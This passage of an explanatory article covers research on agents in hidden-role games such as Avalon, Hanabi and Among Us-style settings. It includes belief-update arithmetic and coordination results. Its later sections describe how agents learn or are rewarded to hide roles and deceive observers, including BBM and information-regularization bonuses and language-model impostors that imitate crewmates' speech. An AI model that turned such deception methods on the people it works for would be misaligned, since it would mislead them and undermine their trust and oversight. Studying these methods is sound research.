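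4. In the next round, players choose moves in proportion to these totals.
5. After many rounds, the program plays the average of the strategies it has gone through.

Suppose Ben is voting on a team and at first approves half the time. Approving would give him a 60% chance of winning and rejecting 40%, so voting this way gives him 50%. Approving is 10 points better than that, so his total for approving rises to 10, while his total for rejecting stays at zero. In the second round he therefore always approves. By then the other players have changed their strategies, and approving gives him 45% while rejecting would give him 50%. His total for rejecting rises to 5 and his total for approving stays at 10, so in the third round he approves two times in three.

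("Counterfactual" refers to how the method weights situations. Each one counts according to how likely it would be if the player in question had done everything possible to reach it.)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. This is not guaranteed with more than two players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test experimentally whether the method works for five.

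### One belief update, worked through

DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal the roles. For a deal ρ and a public history h of everything the table has seen, it calculates

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × [1 if ρ is possible given h, otherwise 0] × π₁(h, ρ) × … × π₅(h, ρ)

Here b(ρ) is the starting probability, 1/60, and πᵢ(h, ρ) is the probability that player i would have acted as they did if ρ were the true deal. The results are then scaled to add up to 1.

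The middle factor removes impossible deals, which the other factors can miss because they are calculated for each player separately. Suppose Clara and Dan go on the first mission and it fails, with one failure card. If both were loyal, each would certainly have chosen success, so the separate factors give this case a probability of 1 × 1, even though two successes can't produce a failed mission.

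Suppose a spy sabotages a two-player mission with probability 0.8. Each of the ten possible pairs of spies occurs in six of the 60 deals.

| Who the spies are | Number of pairs | Probability of the cards, player by player | Total belief without the rule | Total belief with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of Clara and Dan | 6 | 0.8 | 59% | 94% |
| Clara and Dan | 1 | 0.32 | 4% | 6% |
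| Neither of them | 3 | 1 | 37% | 0% |

The 0.32 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, because either spy could be the one who held back. Without the rule, an observer would assign more than a third of the probability to impossible deals.

The table shows the belief of someone who holds no card. Ben knows he is loyal, so he also drops the pairs that include him, and his probability that Dan is a spy becomes 0.55. This is slightly below the 3/5 in the earlier example because two spies this eager to sabotage would usually have played two failure cards.

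The zeros are correct whoever is playing, but the 0.8 may not be, because DeepRole takes such probabilities from its own strategy. If Dan is a human who hardly ever sabotages the first mission, DeepRole's estimate will be inaccurate. Its logical deductions about strangers are reliable, but it interprets their votes and proposals as if they played the way it does.

### The 45 value networks

Five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, more than the number of positions in chess. DeepRole can't search all of them, so it looks ahead only as far as the next proposal and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what comes after. While a game is undecided, each side has won zero, one or two missions, and each round allows up to five proposals. DeepRole has a separate network for each of the 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 combinations.

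A network receives the name of the proposer and the 60 probabilities. Its win-probability layer outputs the resistance's chance of winning under each of the 60 possible deals. Fixed arithmetic then converts these chances into the value of the situation for each player, given each thing that player might privately know. The layer builds in the fact that a game of Avalon can only be won or lost, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Networks with this layer made smaller errors and needed less training data than networks with a more general one.

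Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game, so that each network could use the estimates from networks for later stages. They generated 120,000 random situations for each network and ran 1,500 rounds of regret minimisation on each situation. This took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor.

### Results against programs and people

The researchers simulated games in which zero to four of the first four players were DeepRole, and compared how the fifth player did as DeepRole or as one of five other programs. The other programs included a random player, a hand-written one that reasons logically about who could be a spy, and two tree-search programs from the same family as Whitehouse's. Each group played more than 20,000 games. The fifth player usually did better as DeepRole, and always did when at least two of the other four were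 also DeepRole.

Versions of DeepRole without some of its parts were weaker. The weakest lacked both the rule about impossible deals and the win-probability layer.

People then played with DeepRole on the website ProAvalon, knowing which players were programs. They could chat, but DeepRole wrote nothing and ignored their messages. The table gives the fifth player's win rate, with the number of games in brackets.

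| Fifth player's side | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Human joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 34.4% (4,500) | 25.6% (856) | 51.4% (37) | 40.3% (1,005) |
| Spies | 65.6% (3,000) | 57.8% (595) | 67.4% (43) | 59.7% (670) |
| Both | 46.9% (7,500) | 38.8% (1,451) | 60.0% (80) | 48.1% (1,675) |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole was both a better teammate and a better opponent than another human. The evidence is strong when four of the five players are DeepRoles. When four are humans, it comes from 80 games, and the standard errors are 8.2 percentage points for the resistance and 7.1 for the spies, so neither difference is clear by itself. DeepRole was also a spy in 43 of those 80 games, compared with the 32 expected from a 40% chance, and spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, its overall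 win rate would have been about 58%, which reduces its lead over humans from 12 percentage points to 10.

Still, a program trained without any human games played competitively with people. When it played as a resistance member with four humans, its belief quickly converged on the correct pair of spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it often had not identified them correctly in games where three missions failed.

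When five DeepRole agents played together, those on the resistance team were not especially good at identifying one another. The resistance won 34.4% of games, about half the 2/3 that optimal play with private messages would guarantee.

### Signals that only copies understand

DeepRole learned by playing against itself, which can create habits that only copies of the agent understand. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for up to 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends after three wrong plays.

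Two copies of a program can give hints extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" means "play your leftmost card". The rules don't suggest this, so a newcomer can't know it. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues found that one program hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another, trained separately by the same method, took that hint to mean "play your second card".

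Researchers usually test for such private conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The leading self-play method at the time scored an average of 23.97 when its agents played with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of playing well with a new partner straight away, without having practised together. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins an unfamiliar group and can learn about its teammates as they play. A player in a five-round game of Avalon is somewhere between the two, with a little time to learn about the others.

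Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained together settle on one of the nine and always score 1. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two strangers who both pick from them match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They should both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can identify without having met.

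Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where J is the team's average score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. If one player's blue may be the other's red, "blue means leftmost" stops working and the agents have to find something else.

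Ranks can't be shuffled in this way, since a 1 has to come before a 2. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with Other-Play therefore tend to hint the rank of a card that is ready to play, and their partners often play it without knowing its colour. Some private conventions remain, however. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours doesn't affect.

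Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting whether a card was playable, and that practice without Other-Play gave 17.65. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. Even with Other-Play, 45% of the games ended early because of wrong plays.

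### Strangers who learned by a different method

Agents from two runs of the same training method have a lot in common. In the Carnegie Mellon master's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) also paired Hanabi agents with partners trained by other methods.

| Training method | With copies | With other runs of the same method | With other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
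| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 |
| BEACON, from expert games | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 |

Agents trained by off-belief learning interpret each move as if it came from a fixed reference player, which prevents them from developing their own conventions. They interpreted one another's moves almost perfectly, but they did worse than agents trained by ordinary self-play when paired with agents trained by other methods. A high cross-play score among agents trained by one method can therefore be a misleading guide to how well they play with unfamiliar allies.

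Mirakhor's own method, BEACON, starts from recorded games, which may contain several conventions. An agent trained on such records in the ordinary way tends to learn the most common convention and forget the rest, which Mirakhor calls "convention lock-in". To avoid this, BEACON groups the games by style, trains a specialist agent on each group, and then trains another agent to play well with all the specialists. That agent improves by playing new games, partly by practising on imagined continuations with one of the specialists as its partner. BEACON scored best when paired with unfamiliar methods, but its score of 13.47 is still far below 24.

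Skill does little to prevent this failure. Among the agents that produced Mirakhor's two sets of records, those at the medium level scored 17.92 when playing with copies of themselves but 3.20 with each other. Those at the expert level scored 22.96 with copies of themselves and 1.78 with each other.

Results with unfamiliar programs don't always predict results with people either. In Mirakhor's study with 30 board-game players who didn't know Hanabi, off-belief learning averaged 17.02 points, despite its poor results with other programs. BEACON averaged 17.48, which was not significantly better, and the self-play agent averaged 2.14.

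### Language models as strangers

Language models might have an advantage with strangers, since their training data describes the conventions people use. But they don't always apply the same ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small version of Hanabi with only one life, in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1. The hint also pointed to a useless second yellow 1, and Gemini's plan relied on GPT 5.2 ignoring that card because of an earlier hint. GPT 5.2 instead followed a convention common among human players, under which every hinted card will be worth playing at some point, and played the yellow 1.

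Newer models do much better when they write a complete program to play the game instead of choosing each move themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a game and asked each for a program that would work well with independently written partners. The models could test each draft only against copies of itself. The researchers ran each model in six separate sessions and paired the resulting programs.

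One test used a layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative kitchen game, in which partners have to develop a convention while they play. Self-play agents scored 194 with copies of themselves and −30 with strangers. The best older method scored 23 with strangers, and the four models' programs averaged between 120 and 218. In a nine-card version of the cooperative card game Yokai, in which players also have to remember what they have seen, Other-Play scored 0, the programs scored between 4.3 and 6.9, and pairs of humans scored 5.7.

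The same model wrote the programs in all six sessions, so they are not fully independent of one another. But Chirra and colleagues also found that programs written by different companies' models worked well together. They suggest several reasons for this success, including that the programs take on complementary tasks and predict how a partner will respond.

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that many human players use. The resulting programs beat earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but scored lower than the best methods when paired with copies of themselves or with one another. When the programs were used to guide ordinary self-play training, the trained agents roughly matched the best methods in those last two pairings. They also had the highest scores with the convention-following bot and with bots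 trained on records of human games.

### What changes when some strangers are enemies

Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai have no enemies. A Hanabi player may misunderstand a hint, but she never has to wonder whether a partner wants her to lose. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language models, includes a simple game in which players do have to wonder. One of five players sees which of three answers is correct and advises the group. This informant wants the group to be right with probability 0.7, and otherwise wants it to be wrong. If hostile informants always lie, the advice is correct 70% of the time. The group should still follow the advice, because a blind guess would be right only a third of the time, but it can't trust the advice as much as a Hanabi player trusts a hint.

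In a hidden-role game, the group doesn't know how many of its players will follow a convention sincerely. If the loyal members of an Avalon club reject 90% of the three-player teams they aren't on, and spies who don't know this convention reject half of the teams they aren't on, a loyal player is 1.8 times as likely as a spy to reject such a team. Once the spies learn the convention, they can also reject 90%, and the vote no longer distinguishes them from loyal players.

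Keeping the convention private would stop the spies from copying it, but it would also hurt loyal newcomers. Suppose Clara is loyal but new to the club, and she approves a team she isn't on. In this club, loyal players do this 10% of the time and uninformed spies 50%, so Ben multiplies his odds that she is a spy by five, which raises a probability of 1/2 to 0.83. In Hanabi, a team loses some points when a partner doesn't know the convention. In a hidden-role game, Clara looks like an enemy, and the resistance may leave her off its missions even though she is loyal.

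With Other-Play, an agent could train with randomly shuffled seats so that it never came to depend on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting the first two players. Its signals would then be easier for unfamiliar allies to understand, but also for unfamiliar enemies. That suits an ordinary resistance player, who has little to hide, but Merlin would gain less because the Assassin could read the same signals.

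Mirakhor's thesis suggests that unfamiliar opponents are also harder to deceive. It tested language models in Among Us, where "impostors" hide among a ship's crew. When the models faced a different model instead of a copy of themselves, the largest declines were on the impostors' side. Tests against familiar opponents can therefore make an agent's disguise look better than it is. This concern also applies to D-BOS, whose agents learn alongside the opponents they try to influence.

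## Do learning agents hide their roles, with and without a reward for it?

An agent rewarded only for winning may still learn to hide its role, because agents that others can identify tend to lose. Researchers can also reward an agent separately for hiding. Some of the clearest evidence on what happens without this separate reward comes from robots that had no roles but had reason to keep food to themselves.

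### Robots that signalled to relatives and misled strangers

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred simulated robots for 500 generations. Ten robots at a time searched for food in a square arena, three metres wide, that also held poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others there might lose its place.

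A robot's artificial genome set the 30 connection strengths of a small neural network, which controlled the robot's movements and its light. The light had no preset meaning. The first genomes were random, and the researchers bred each new generation from the most successful fifth of the previous one. The ten robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and the researchers chose either the best individual robots or the best colonies as parents. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

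| Robots in a colony | Parents | What the blue light came to mean | Performance compared with colonies that had no blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Food in 12 runs, poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading, since robots lit up far from the food | Worse |

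The meaning of the light was a convention, like those that Hanabi programs develop. Food signals worked better than poison signals, with average scores of 260 and 197 among clones bred from the best colonies. But none of these 20 runs switched conventions in the last 200 generations, because a robot that used the light differently would have confused the others.

Unrelated robots that competed as individuals lit up away from the food, but in 17 of the 20 runs the others still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and his co-authors suggest how this could have happened. At first the robots switched their lights on at random, and because most of them were at the food, most of the light came from there. Robots that followed the light therefore did well. Once following was common, a robot could do better by lighting up away from the food.

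Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how well the direction of light from these competitors predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The light was most informative in generation 16, at about 0.12, and then became much less so as the robots learned to keep it off near the food. After generation 52, they used it less near the food than near the poison.

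But the robots never completely stopped lighting up at the food. As hiding spread, the light became less informative and other robots responded to it less. A robot then lost less by lighting up at the food, so the pressure to hide weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never used their lights at the food, but 11.2% had them on more than half of the time they spent there.

Even a robot that rarely signals can help reveal the food's location by being there. When the researchers lowered the mutation rate halfway through, robots at the food had their lights on 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light was still as informative, because the robots were also better at finding the food and more of them gathered around it.

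A third experiment, in Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, comes closer to a game with both allies and enemies because it mixed clones and unrelated robots in groups of eight. In one arrangement, six robots were clones of each other and two were unrelated to any other robot, so each clone had five relatives to inform and two competitors to keep away. Across five such arrangements, the more closely related the robots were on average, the more reliably the light indicated where the food was.

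The robots could not show the light to just their relatives, so evolution could only make it more or less informative to everyone. Dan has the same limitation when he votes in the open.

The same experiment shows that unrelated robots hid information about the food because others were watching. When the researchers made all the robots blind to blue light, unrelated robots gave away more about the food than when others could see their light. Selection did not discourage this because no robot could exploit the information. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, but the total amount of signalling did not increase, so how often robots signalled was a poor guide to how honest they were.

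### An impostor with no reward for disguise

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave learning agents roles to hide. Their game, developed at DeepMind, resembles Among Us. Four crewmates collect fuel cells and drop them into a grate in the middle of a map. One impostor, who knows everybody's role, tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The crewmates win if they deliver enough fuel or vote the impostor out. The impostor wins if only one crewmate is left in play.

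The players can't talk. A voting phase starts every 200 steps and whenever a crewmate outside the beam's reach sees the impostor fire it. Voting lasts 25 steps, during which players can see how the others voted a moment ago and change their own votes. Anyone with at least half of the final votes goes to jail for the rest of the game.

Each member of the winning team gets 4 points and each loser gets −4. To help the agents learn, crewmates also earn 0.25 for picking up or delivering fuel, and the impostor earns 1 for freezing a crewmate, who loses 1. The impostor gets no reward for looking innocent, but firing in front of a witness triggers a vote, so secrecy has some value under the ordinary rules.

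The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One used a standard learning method called A3C. During training, the other practised predicting who the impostor was, and the part of it that estimates how well a game is going could see all the roles and distances. The agent had no access to this hidden information when it chose its moves. One learner always played the impostor and four others always played crewmates, though their colours changed from game to game. The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times, for a billion steps each time.

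| How most games ended after training | Runs with the extra help | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmates voted the impostor out | 3 | 0 |
| Crewmates delivered the fuel | 2 | 0 |
| The impostor froze the crewmates | 5 | 10 |

Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, meaning that the learning process got stuck there, and point out that they are not Nash equilibria. Once one side won quickly and reliably, the other had too little useful experience to learn a counter-strategy. The researchers also chose the game's settings to produce as many different strategies as possible, so other settings might produce less variety.

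In some runs the impostor learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone, which is a way to hide the evidence. It may also have become harder to identify. In the runs that the crewmates came to dominate, their predictions of the impostor's identity improved early. By the end, crewmates in all the runs predicted about equally well, and the researchers think the impostor had probably improved in the meantime. This evidence is indirect because they didn't measure how much an impostor changed its behaviour to avoid suspicion.

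In the ten runs without extra help, the crewmates rarely stopped the impostor, whose beam was enough to win most games. This suggests that an impostor may not need much disguise if nobody has learned to look for it. Similarly, the robots were under less pressure to hide when other robots paid less attention to their lights.

Crewmates learned to recognise trustworthy partners without talking. In runs where they won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in two pairs, and the members of a pair usually voted alike. Human players of Among Us use a similar buddy system, because if one partner disappears, the other knows whom to accuse. The researchers sorted the players by distance before averaging ten games. That alone makes one pair look close, but it doesn't explain why the members of a pair voted alike.

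In one example game, voting was still quite unreliable. The impostor tried to freeze the pink crewmate and missed. The others couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they voted pink out. The impostor then shot at green and missed. Green voted against the impostor almost continuously, and eventually enough of the others did the same for the crewmates to win.

*Hidden Agenda* later became one of the test games in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), where the two teams' rewards sum to zero. Impostors that can speak have also learned a kind of disguise. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), language-model impostors trained against crewmates over several rounds came to imitate how crewmates talk, probably because language models readily copy the style of whoever spoke before them. The crewmates sometimes believed them but still won between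 51% and 56% of games.

### Paying an agent to reveal or hide its goal

If the game itself gives an agent too little reason to hide, researchers can change the reward. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did this for an agent called Alice, who knows which of two places is worth reaching. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without Bob or any model of how he thinks, and her training maximises

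J = E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

Here E[r] is her expected reward from the task, and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her goal G and her action A, given her situation S. The mutual information measures how much, on average, an observer who knows her habits would learn about her goal from seeing her action. Alice earns extra for revealing her goal if β is positive and for hiding it if β is negative.

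To calculate the information, the researchers compare how Alice acts when she has a particular goal g with how she acts on average over all her goals. If π_g(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s when her goal is g, and π₀(a | s) is the average probability, then each situation contributes

Σₐ π_g(a | s) × log[π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

Suppose the goals are in the top left and top right corners and are equally likely. On a certain square, Alice goes left 90% of the time if her goal is on the left and 10% of the time if it is on the right, and otherwise she goes right. On average she goes left half the time, so the square gives away

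0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

If she always went straight towards her goal, an observer would learn 1 bit, enough to identify the goal. If she went up regardless of her goal, the observer would learn nothing about it and could only guess.

Alice receives β times this amount at every step, on top of her ordinary reward. She therefore learns to adjust what she does now and to head for places where her later moves will reveal more or less. The researchers also developed a version that uses only her positions, for observers who can't see her actions.

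They first tried both versions on a five-by-five grid, where the right corner was worth 1 point and the wrong one −1. They set β to 0.025, 0 or −0.025, so in the version based on actions the extra reward was never more than 0.025 points a step. That was enough to make Alice prefer one route over another of the same length. She turned towards her goal on her first move when she was rewarded for sharing it, but went up as far as she could before turning when she was rewarded for hiding it.

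Next, the researchers fixed Alice's behaviour and trained Bob. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it, and she reached it first more often, by a similar margin. Without a bonus, Alice's routes were a random mixture of the two styles, and Bob's results were closer to his results with the Alice that shared the goal. The researchers trained ten Bobs for each Alice and used the best, so Alice had to hide the goal from a capable observer.

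In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She needed a key to open a door. Each door had its own key nearby, but picking one up showed which door she wanted. A master key on the longer route opened both doors. Bob had a shorter distance to travel than Alice, so she could win only if he learned her choice late.

With β at 0 or 0.25, Alice took the short route, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every game. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of cases, and Bob then beat or tied her in far fewer than half of the games. Nobody raced Alice during training, so the bonus was the detour's only benefit until she played against Bob.

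The approach is limited for hidden-role games because Alice's designers have to know in advance whether Bob is a friend or an enemy to choose the sign of β. There is also only one β, so if a friend and an enemy were both watching, Alice would inform both or neither.

### How Bayesian belief manipulation works

Aitchison and colleagues developed Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), a method that tracks what each observer believes and gives the agent a bonus for actions that should lower the observer's belief in the agent's true role.

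Take a red soldier in Rescue the General who is watched by a blue one. When the red soldier takes an action a, BBM calculates the Bayes factor

ρ = π_red(a | h) / [P(red) × π_red(a | h) + P(green) × π_green(a | h) + P(blue) × π_blue(a | h)]

P(red) is the probability that the observer assigns to red, and π_red(a | h) is the probability that a red soldier would take action a, where h is what the observer thinks the soldier has seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief in red is the old one multiplied by ρ. The soldier's bonus is −log ρ (natural log), and BBM sums the bonuses over all observers.

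A blue soldier who has seen nothing yet assigns any other soldier a 0.2 probability of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. The table shows two actions the red soldier might take.

| Action | Probability from red | Probability from green or blue | Average over roles | ρ | Observer's new belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of red | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2.78 | 0.56 | −1.02 |
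| Unusual for red | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.11 | +0.59 |

Since each ρ is the new belief divided by the old one, the bonuses for one observer add up in a simple way. If early and late bonuses count equally, the total for a game is

log(first belief / last belief)

A red soldier ends up with log(0.2/1), or −1.61, if a blue soldier identifies it with certainty, and with log(0.2/0.05), or +1.39, if it lowers the blue soldier's belief in its true identity to 0.05. The blue soldier's beliefs in between don't affect the result.

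The formula's inputs are hard to estimate because the red soldier doesn't know what a blue soldier sees or believes. The red soldier needs a second-order theory of mind, which is a model of what another player believes about you. For example, a shot towards the general looks suspicious only if the blue soldier thinks the red soldier knew the general was there. BBM therefore has prediction modules that learn during training to estimate other soldiers' roles, what they can see and what they think the agent can see. The last input is how likely each action would be if the soldier had a different role, which the policy network can calculate.

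BBM is closely related to Strouse and colleagues' method. If observers still hold their starting beliefs, the average of log ρ over the soldier's possible actions equals the quantity that Alice's bonus multiplies by β. A reward of −log ρ is then equivalent to setting β to −1, except that BBM keeps updating the observers' beliefs during the game.

That average can't be negative, so a red soldier can't get a positive bonus on average from observers who know how it behaves and what it can see. The second action in the table gives a bonus of 0.59, but red takes it only one time in 20. The other 19 times, it does something slightly more common among red soldiers than among the rest, and loses 0.04. On average it loses about 0.01. It does best by behaving exactly like the average soldier, which reveals nothing about its role and gives a bonus of zero. To make observers less accurate on average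 than they were at the start, it has to exploit their mistakes, for instance about what it can see.

### Results with and without the bonus

Aitchison and colleagues trained agents in the Rescue scenario in eight separate runs. Red received the BBM bonus in only four of them, and blue and green never received it.

Without the bonus, red did not become deceptive, even though it had the most reason to hide its role. Perhaps it lost too often to learn much from winning. Under the game's payoffs, its average score of −8.71 means that it avoided defeat in only 6% to 9% of games, depending on how many of those ended in a kill and how many at the time limit. With so few successes, red would have had trouble discovering a disguise that slightly improved its chances. Losing teams in *Hidden Agenda* had the same difficulty.

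Blue soldiers behaved honestly. Green became deceptive without being rewarded for it, possibly because blue soldiers are less likely to shoot a lumberjack that passes for one of them. So the game alone produced some deception, though not in the role for which the researchers had designed the bonus.

| | Red receives the bonus | Red does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue assigns to true roles | 0.617 | 0.707 |
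| Red's average score | −7.21 | −8.71 |
| Games in which red avoids defeat, calculated from its score | 14% to 19% | 6% to 9% |

With the bonus, red avoided defeat roughly twice as often. However, there were only four runs of each kind, and the uncertainty intervals for blue's role predictions overlap, so the difference of 0.09 could partly be luck.

Aitchison and colleagues also make the stronger claim that blue soldiers who faced the deceptive red would have scored higher without observing anything. These soldiers scored 0.617, while they calculate that a blue soldier with no observations would score 0.659. An observer who correctly understands how others behave doesn't lose accuracy on average by watching them, so observing could have hurt blue only if red had actively misled it, for example by changing its habits faster than blue could update its predictions. But 0.659 lies inside the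 uncertainty interval around 0.617, so the experiment is weak evidence for this claim.

The source of 0.659 is also unclear. A blue soldier that knows its own role and how many soldiers have each role would assign the six true roles probabilities of 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their arithmetic mean is 0.53 and their geometric mean is 0.45. If either mean is the right comparison, blue learned something by watching even when red was trying to deceive it.

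The gain in red's score may not be reliable either, since Sane and colleagues later found that BBM made red win less often. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) ranks deceptive systems by risk and puts BBM in the lowest class. It describes the method as highly valid inside its game and almost useless outside it, because everyday deception rarely involves a fixed set of roles, clearly separate actions and observers who calculate probabilities for each role. The point about everyday deception is convincing, but given the overlapping intervals and the later results, the evidence that BBM works well inside the game is weaker than that description suggests.

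### Why the bonus can't serve two audiences

BBM sums −log ρ over every observer, whether ally or enemy. This causes no problem for the red soldier in Rescue, who has no teammates, but it rewards an agent that has allies for confusing them.

Suppose Ana is Merlin in a five-player game of Avalon and trains with BBM. At the start, Ben and Clara each give her a 1/4 chance of being Merlin, a 1/4 chance of being an ordinary resistance player and a 1/2 chance of being a spy. Dan and Eva each give her a 1/3 chance of being Merlin. As in the earlier example, any resistance player takes the loyal action with probability 0.6, and a spy takes it with probability 0.2. They take the alternative, more spy-like action with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

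| Ana's action | ρ for Ben and for Clara | Bonus from the two of them | ρ for Dan and for Eva | Bonus from the two of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1.50 | −0.81 | 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Like a spy | 0.67 | +0.81 | 1 | 0 | +0.81 |

The loyal action is ideal for Merlin, but BBM penalizes her for it and rewards her for looking like a spy to the players who have to vote for her teams. If the reward for winning the game were large enough, she might learn to be loyal despite the bonus.

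BBM also penalizes private signals between allies. If Dan is a blind spy and shares a secret list of bits with Eva, his first matching bit raises her belief that he is a spy from 0.25 to 0.4 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. This is exactly what he wants, but he receives a BBM penalty of log(0.4/0.25), or 0.47, for it.

Rescue the General could have exposed this problem if blue soldiers, who need to recognise each other, had received the BBM bonus. A blue soldier with the bonus would get more reward by making the other three doubt that it was blue, and might be shot as a result.

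Researchers could reverse the sign for allies, so that an agent earned +log ρ when an ally recognised it and −log ρ when an enemy did. In Ana's case, this would turn the loyal action's −0.81 into +0.81. Researchers know everyone's roles during training, so they could calculate this bonus even for a blind spy who doesn't know his partner. But they would still have to decide how to weigh recognition by allies against recognition by enemies, and the right balance changes during a game. Merlin most needs trust before a vote and secrecy before the final guess.

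In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) gave agents a bonus for accurately predicting what the others believe. An agent can increase its bonus by predicting better or by creating situations that make the others' beliefs easier to predict. The bonus itself favors neither informing nor misleading the others, so which the agent does depends on the task. During training, the method compares each prediction with the other agents' actual beliefs, which their networks represent explicitly.

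The test used two cooperating agents and one adversary on a map with two landmarks, one of which was the target. The cooperating agents received clues about which landmark was the target. The adversary had to infer this from their movements and wanted to reach the target quickly. All the agents in the table also practised forming their own beliefs about the target.

| Who received the bonus | Cooperating agents' score | Adversary's score |
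|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The cooperating agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the bonus did better, and its opponents did worse. These results are preliminary, coming from five training runs for each row in one simple task. The researchers report only scores and general impressions of how the agents moved, not how often the adversary was wrong about the target. Even without the bonus, the cooperating agents usually went to different landmarks. Spreading out gives the adversary little to follow, but it also guarantees that one cooperating agent is at the target, so they may not have been hiding anything on purpose. With the bonus, they sometimes swapped landmarks as well.

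Everyone in this task knew who the adversary was, so the two cooperating agents did not have to identify each other or risk exposing themselves by trying.

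## Can an agent learn whom to inform and whom to mislead?

BBM's agent is designed to mislead everyone. Sane and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from the game's rewards whom to inform and whom to mislead. Their method, differentiable belief-based opponent shaping (D-BOS), estimates what each observer believes about the agent and learns how much reward tends to follow from different combinations of beliefs. It then adjusts the agent's behaviour to bring about the better combinations. Ideally, a blind spy trained this way would learn that he earns more reward by informing his partner and misleading everyone else.

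### Shaping how an opponent learns

D-BOS adapts an idea from research on opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change other agents. The best-known method comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and goes by the initials LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers (parameters) that determine how two players behave, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first player's expected reward. A "naive" learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ as if θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent tries to raise

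V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make for its own benefit. That change depends partly on θ₁, so the agent can steer it.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Pairs of naive learners nearly always ended up defecting, with an average score of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, usually because they had learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

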